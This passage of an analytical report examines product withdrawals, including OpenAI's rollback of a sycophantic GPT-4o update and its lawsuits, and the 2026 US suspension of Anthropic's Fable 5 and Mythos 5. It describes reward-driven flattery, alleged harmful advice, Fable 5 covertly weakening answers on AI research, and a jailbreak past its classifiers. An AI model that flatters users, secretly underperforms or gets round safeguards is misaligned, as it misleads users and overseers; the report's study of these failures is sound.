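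Waymo responded faster to a problem on freeways, with a similar result. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had changed its operations, but on May 18 seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the Safety Board asked for more information before deciding on June 8 to issue a recall. Waymo began updating the cars on June 16 and returning them to freeways on June 25.

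In November, Waymo's cars were again driving into construction zones. On November 11, the California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then also stopped freeway driving in its other US markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

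| Recall | Vehicles | First limit on use or release | Fix begins | Recall decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla false braking, 2021 | 11,728 | October 24 | October 25 | October 26 |
| Waymo school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | None reported | November 5 | December 2 |
| Tesla rear camera, 2026 | 218,868 | April 10 | April 11 | April 27 |
| Waymo freeways, 2026 | 3,871 | April, then again on May 19 | June 16 | June 8 |

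In three of these four cases, the company started the repair before it decided on a recall. So a software recall is often more a duty to explain a withdrawal or repair already under way than a way of withdrawing a product. The explanation isn't always complete. After a separate recall over flooded roads, NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because the report didn't describe the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

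The recall system is also weak at checking repairs. NHTSA doesn't have to approve a fix before the cars return, so Waymo decided for itself in June that its cars were ready for freeways. In November the DMV took over that decision for California.

### Did the withdrawal ruin Cruise?

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. Waymo kept growing, and by late 2025 it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

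Cruise's managers didn't choose to stop. They kept the cars running for three weeks, until the DMV intervened, and by then the regulators no longer trusted what the company told them. Cruise lost its revenue and more than a year of driverless operation while its rival gained riders and experience, but those losses followed a forced stop, so they don't show that a company should never stop voluntarily. If Cruise had grounded the fleet on October 3 and described the dragging plainly, the DMV might still have suspended it, since safety was one of the agency's two reasons, but Cruise would have had a much better chance of getting back on the road within a few months.

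Waymo's record also suggests that a company can survive withdrawals. Its December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and its November 2026 recall covered 4,488, the latter figure according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) still calls the company the "virtually undisputed leader" in robotaxis.

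The comparison with Waymo isn't entirely fair to Cruise. Waymo stopped driving on freeways but continued on other streets, so it still had customers, and its freeway incidents injured nobody. It also had a richer parent company. Cruise was already losing enormous sums before the collision, and GM might eventually have given up on it anyway. Concealment probably turned a temporary halt into a very long one, and GM was unwilling to keep funding a company that couldn't say when it would resume service.

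## GPT-4o: the 2025 rollback and the return of a retired model

No agency like NHTSA oversees chatbots in the United States, so OpenAI decided for itself to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and finished withdrawing it within five days. That August it removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, then brought the model back after users protested. Withdrawing the update was easy because few people wanted to keep it, but retiring the model was much harder because some users had grown attached to the same agreeable manner that worried its critics.

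### How OpenAI trained the update

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts of the April failure, for each update staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch.

The base model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec) and liked by users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

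The April update changed how the model used memory, user feedback and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

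An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while user ratings give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total score is a weighted average of the two. Two separate changes then each shift 20 percentage points of the weight to user ratings.

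| Changes made | Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Both | 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

When staff test either change alone, the frank answer scores much higher than the flattering one. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, so training makes the model more likely to flatter.

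OpenAI found that the version of GPT-4o it rolled back in 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this behavior raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions, and the results on its behavior generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users of the old one. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it.

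The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process.

The best warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results from its other tests. It launched the model and later called that decision "the wrong call".

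In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. The trial deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it, because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a trial, whether or not its answers are good for people.

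OpenAI could have waited a week to find out what the testers had noticed. Their warning was vague, and a company that cancelled a launch whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little, but OpenAI has not described any deadline or rival launch that would have made a week's delay damaging.

In its two accounts, OpenAI did not say who made the decision or mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. A change in a chatbot's personality fell outside the usual work of the Safety Advisory Group, which deals with severe harm.

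### From launch to rollback

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covers the episode day by day and, together with OpenAI's account, gives a fairly complete timeline.

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins sending out the update |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 | Press coverage quotes Sam Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery |
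| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users have the earlier version back by morning, and paying users get it during the day |

People first raised alarm publicly within about a day of the full launch, and OpenAI began the rollback two days after that. The company spent the weekend monitoring user feedback and its own data. Altman had said on social media that a fix was coming, but he had also praised the update for improving the model's intelligence and personality.

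The Sunday night fix changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. A company can edit them for all users at once without replacing the model. OpenAI said the edit quickly reduced much of the harm. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive who had worked on the Bing chatbot, pointed out that sycophancy learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so instructions can't simply turn it off. The edit was useful mainly because OpenAI replaced the model soon afterward.

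The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved users gradually to keep the service stable. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a fault lasting four or five days could reach many of them.

OpenAI lost very little by reverting, because the previous version had been running until the week before and hardly anyone had built a product around the new one or grown used to it. As with Tesla's two-day rollback, the fault was obvious to users. A flaw that users enjoyed, or one that appeared only in long private conversations, might have lasted much longer.

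### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability, hallucination and an unsuitable personality. It would do so even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even when the user trial looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

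It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- sometimes offer a new model to volunteers before its general release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations;
- give users more control over the model's personality.

OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. Its GPT-5 safety report, published that August, included results from a sycophancy test. By January 2026, users could choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT was. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. That decision fits the 2025 rule, although the model's problems were much closer to traditional safety concerns than flattery is.

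It is harder for outsiders to tell whether testers' impressions now carry more weight. To show that they do, OpenAI would have to describe a launch it delayed because staff felt uneasy about a model that had passed its tests.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). GPT-5 remained available alongside it, so this was not a rollback.

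OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work, especially creative work, to the new model. They also preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI used their feedback to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that its newer models now had the improvements users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also wanted to concentrate on the models that most people used.

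The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. If it refers to all ChatGPT users, and there were still only 500 million of them, it represents half a million people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so the share was higher among subscribers, who could. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 subscribed, 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o daily.

Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before the deadline. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a psychologist's view that "feel-good hormones" make such a model hard to give up.

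Business and education customers could use GPT-4o a little longer, until April 3, inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also states that the model remains available through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

### Attachment as a cost of withdrawal

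In the threshold rule, users' attachment to a model weighs against reverting it, and not only for financial reasons. A customer who loses a favorite product may switch to a rival, but someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for company may be distressed, so a sudden withdrawal could hurt the people it was meant to protect. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before it finally retired GPT-4o, and subscribers had been able to use both it and newer models for six months. These arrangements probably helped, but a committee responding to an urgent danger can't offer them.

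User protests are also hard for a committee to interpret. They show that people want a model, but people who depend on it emotionally will want to keep it whether or not it is good for them. OpenAI's user trial in April had the same weakness.

When a developer replaces an agreeable model with one more willing to disagree, some users will find the new model cold and ask for the old one. The developer can respond by making the new model warmer, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A model can be warm without flattering users, and can still tell them that they are wrong. But the easiest way to please users who miss an agreeable model is to bring back some of its agreeableness, especially if a rival is offering it.

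Keeping the old model available also carries risks, as a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan illustrates. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping it completely over about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she died on or about February 12, the day before OpenAI removed the model. The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

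OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognizing when someone may need urgent attention. No court has ruled on the parents' claims, and a newer model might have given her the same advice. But if OpenAI is right about its newer models, keeping GPT-4o for subscribers who liked it left them with weaker protection.

### Keeping old models for a rollback

A developer can return to an old model only if it has kept the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly. Storing weights is cheap and guarantees that a fallback model at least exists.

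To roll back quickly, a developer needs the old model's stored files and enough computers to run it for all users. The old model also has to work with features and safety filters that the company has added since. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to restore a version that it had been running the week before. Restoring a model that had been in storage for a year would probably take much longer.

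OpenAI's arrangements for business customers serve this purpose better, although it made them for a different reason. It promises developers notice before it removes a model from the API. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organizations turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt to new ones. Both keep older models running and give the company recent experience of how they behave.

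OpenAI retires models quickly in ChatGPT. It had removed GPT-5.1 by March 11, 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o, and automatically moved old conversations to newer models. This leaves fewer flawed models in use, but also fewer fallbacks ready for hundreds of millions of people.

The safest arrangement may be to keep the last one or two models ready to run without offering them to the public. The company would have to pay for computers that bring in no revenue most of the time and keep testing those models for flaws.

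The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 may also have had serious flaws. Several families are suing OpenAI over conversations that took place after the rollback, when users had the version the company considered more balanced. On May 31, 2025, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, told ChatGPT that the herbal drug kratom was making him nauseous. His parents allege that the chatbot suggested taking the sedative Xanax as well, although he hadn't asked about it. They blame GPT-4o's advice for his death from an accidental overdose, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. That August, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after the chatbot allegedly encouraged his delusions.

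These are allegations, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again in the meantime. If the allegations are true, the rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left users with a model that could still do serious harm. The obvious fault in the April update may even have made the earlier version look safer than it was.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o's release

Lawyers for families suing OpenAI argue that the company should have held GPT-4o back. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the model to market for money (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). Seven more California suits followed in November, all claiming that OpenAI limited safety testing to launch sooner (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental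 health*, 2025).

The plaintiffs allege that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on May 14, 2024, and ordered GPT-4o's launch for May 13. International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports their claim that OpenAI fitted months of planned safety testing into one week to meet that date. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, adds in a press release that OpenAI's Preparedness team later called the process "squeezed". Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

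OpenAI disputes this. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, it said that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted selectively from his chats and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

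OpenAI's reply about testing doesn't settle whether the testing was rushed, because a model can pass every test in a week. The launch dates fit the plaintiffs' account, but they don't prove why Altman chose May 13. Internal messages from that spring would be much better evidence.

Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI rushed, they still have to connect the rush to the deaths. More time for testing might not have helped, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy even a year later. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times, so the model people used in mid-2025 was not quite the one it had tested that week. The plaintiffs could argue more simply that OpenAI had a year to add the missing test and staff who knew about the risk.

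The cases are still at an early stage. On February 3, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California combined 12 suits into one coordinated proceeding and recommended San Francisco as the site. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the suits until a trial judge took over. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

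A federal judge has also allowed a separate suit by Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the state case over his mother's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge ruled only on whether the two cases overlapped too much. As far as is publicly known, no court has decided whether OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon.

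In October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with large identical passages. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and of moving from one release to the next without enough testing. They also treat some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

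If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI and its rivals will have to count more of the harm to users, which would lower their threshold for a rollback. A win would also make it more expensive to keep an older, less safe model available for people who prefer it.

Lawsuits could also make companies less open. OpenAI's admission that it launched the April update despite testers' doubts is useful to other developers but also to the lawyers suing OpenAI, so the next company to withdraw a model may publish a much shorter explanation.

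The lawsuits against OpenAI depend heavily on whether the courts consider ChatGPT a product. Product liability law generally doesn't cover services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a similar case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the family's complaints concerned specific design features. The families suing OpenAI make the same kind of complaint about GPT-4o's flattery, memory and imitation of human empathy.

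## Claude Mythos and Fable, 2026: withheld, released, ordered offline, restored

OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update on its own initiative. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch, and Anthropic ended up cutting off every user worldwide. It restored the public model 19 days later. In April, Anthropic had voluntarily held back an earlier model with similar abilities as a precaution.

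### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, for the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing whether a model might damage internal systems before letting employees use it widely. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on February 24.

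Employees then found that the model could, without human help, discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. That skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public, and chose a restricted release under a program called Project Glasswing instead.

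Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work. The company offered up to $100 million in free usage and planned to charge participants after that, so it still expected some income from the model.

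Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and described three that developers had already repaired:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing it.
- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an attacker with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine when used together.

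For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about them but lets the company prove later that it had them at the time.

In its overview of the release decision, Anthropic names no executive or committee, but says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It withheld the model mainly because of the model's cybersecurity skills.

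Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, but the delay could still permanently reduce the harm, since an attacker with an equally capable model can't use a flaw that somebody has already repaired. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the decision, agreed with it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

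### What had changed by June 9

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On June 9 it decided its safeguards were strong enough, and released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. They look for content involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice, so Anthropic in effect rolls back the model for that one answer. More than 95% of early sessions involved no switch.

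In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, a change some customers disliked. The company acknowledged that the classifiers would block many harmless requests and said it accepted this to release the model sooner.

Another restriction lasted about a day. Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company had backed down by June 10. Their objection seems fair, because users who aren't notified that an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of trying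 another tool.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, or ways past Fable 5's safeguards. They looked above all for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

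The UK institute made some progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, and that a developer should make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

The US government's part in this testing was voluntary. According to Demir (2026), an unnamed source told Axios that the government had also approved Fable 5's release. Whatever that approval involved, the government did not stand by it for long.

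### The afternoon of June 12

Researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards soon after the launch. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the models to the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to its models. Nothing public suggests that Jassy acted in bad faith, and Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown.

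The order followed on Friday, June 12.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials tell Anthropic to roll back both models, citing a national security threat |
| 2:30 p.m. | The reported 90-minute deadline runs out |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls |
| By midnight | Anthropic has disabled both models for every user |

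Demir relays the first two times from Axios' source. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, gives the last one.

The two sides describe the hours before the letter differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says it received an ultimatum without technical details and that nobody genuinely asked it to cooperate. Both accounts may describe the same conversation. If officials demanded a rollback within 90 minutes and Anthropic asked what the threat was, the officials could have taken the question as a refusal.

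Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. At a House hearing in July, he declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter, in remarks quoted by S&P Global (2026). He added that the government had evaluated the risk itself, but his answer does not rule out that a call prompted the evaluation.

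### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

The letter required a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's models, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. It did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, and US citizens and lawful residents could legally have kept their access.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only quick way to comply was to shut everyone out. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, but not their nationality. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, the restriction could reach internal tools, coding software and automated agents that pass requests to the model.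 Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of business customers to check their own users, and a mistake could have broken the law.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a consultancy's guide for businesses, reports that the Claude app and Anthropic's coding tool switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Software that called Fable 5 directly returned errors unless its developers had arranged a substitute. Most users therefore had a good fallback model, which they had used until the week before, as ChatGPT's users had in April 2025.

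Mythos 5's users were worse off because Opus 4.8 was a much weaker substitute for their work. As Anthropic described the order, they could have gone back to Mythos Preview, but it's unclear how many did.

The inclusion of Mythos 5 is also harder to explain. Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 was designed to run without that safeguard for organizations Anthropic had selected. Mythos 5 may have been included for a different reason, as one report suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) says that this report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

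### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor.

Anthropic's argument depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block requests that are clearly dangerous and requests that could serve either attack or defense. They also block a further band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was the widest the company had ever used. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides jailbreaks into three kinds according to how far they get:

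1. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, where answers are unlikely to help an attacker.
2. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior.
3. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the first group. It repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's June 12 statement did not mention this code, which made the finding sound slightly milder than it was. But every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

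This is strong evidence about the weakness Amazon found. If Opus 4.8 can do everything in Amazon's report, H in the threshold rule is close to zero.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is less useful as evidence of what might have come next. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Three days after launch, an official could reasonably have seen a small gap as a sign of larger ones. To use invented numbers, if there was a 2% chance of a universal jailbreak within a month, and it would do $5 billion more damage than anyone could do with Opus 4.8, the expected harm would be $100 million, and a shutdown costing $60 million would be worth it. If the chance was 1%, the expected harm would be $50 million, and the shutdown would not be worth it. The comparison can't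 show which probability is closer to the truth, because it covers only the gap that Amazon had already found.

Outside opinion mostly favored Anthropic. Hoefer reports that a security researcher who saw the underlying work described it as defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". According to Digital Applied, more than 100 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. If its testers already held that view on June 12, the order is difficult to justify, but Anthropic does not say when they reached it.

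### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls on a particular AI model.

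Export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. So the order's legality depends largely on whether Anthropic releases technology when its model answers a question.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access is probably not an export. Users see only the model's replies, never its weights or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can use enough replies to train a copy, so access amounts to a slow release. But a programmer can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, and the deemed export rule still doesn't cover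 finished programs.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the order at least plausible on its face and sets out three things that Commerce might be controlling:

| What Commerce controls | How well export law fits | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Well, because they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle them |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if they help people build controlled items such as attack software | Users who can get past the safeguards |
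| All use of the model | Poorly, because the law has not traditionally covered online software | Every foreign national |

The government chose the broadest of these. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

A narrower problem is that one of the regulations Commerce cited in the letter deals with military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to citizens of every country, including close allies. The order did not specify which military use it was meant to prevent. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which looks like a better fit.

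On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American corporate customer whose software developers work in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26, Commerce began by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations that operate and protect critical infrastructure. About 100 of them regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The permission also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, Tech Policy Press reported. This ended one of the stranger effects of the original order, which had barred some of Anthropic's researchers from the model they needed to repair.

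On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, as Anthropic was then still working with the government on access for its remaining American and foreign partners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. These terms appear in Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

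- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

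Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8, but it flags harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at programming and would not answer basic biology questions.

The repair dealt with only one jailbreak technique, and Anthropic said to expect others, so the government can't have lifted the order because Fable 5 could no longer be jailbroken. It probably cared at least as much about the promises of early access and quick reporting as about the repair, since those would help it deal with the next weakness.

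There was still no agreed way to judge how serious the next jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have started to draft a scale with four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first. A shared scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on June 12, instead of the word "jailbreak". But companies that sell these models are writing it, and they have an interest in low scores, so the government would need to be able to check the scoring.

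### What the shutdown cost

Neither of Anthropic's two statements on the shutdown gives a figure for lost revenue or customers. The loss was probably modest for a model of this importance. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses depended on it, and Anthropic kept earning money from Opus 4.8.

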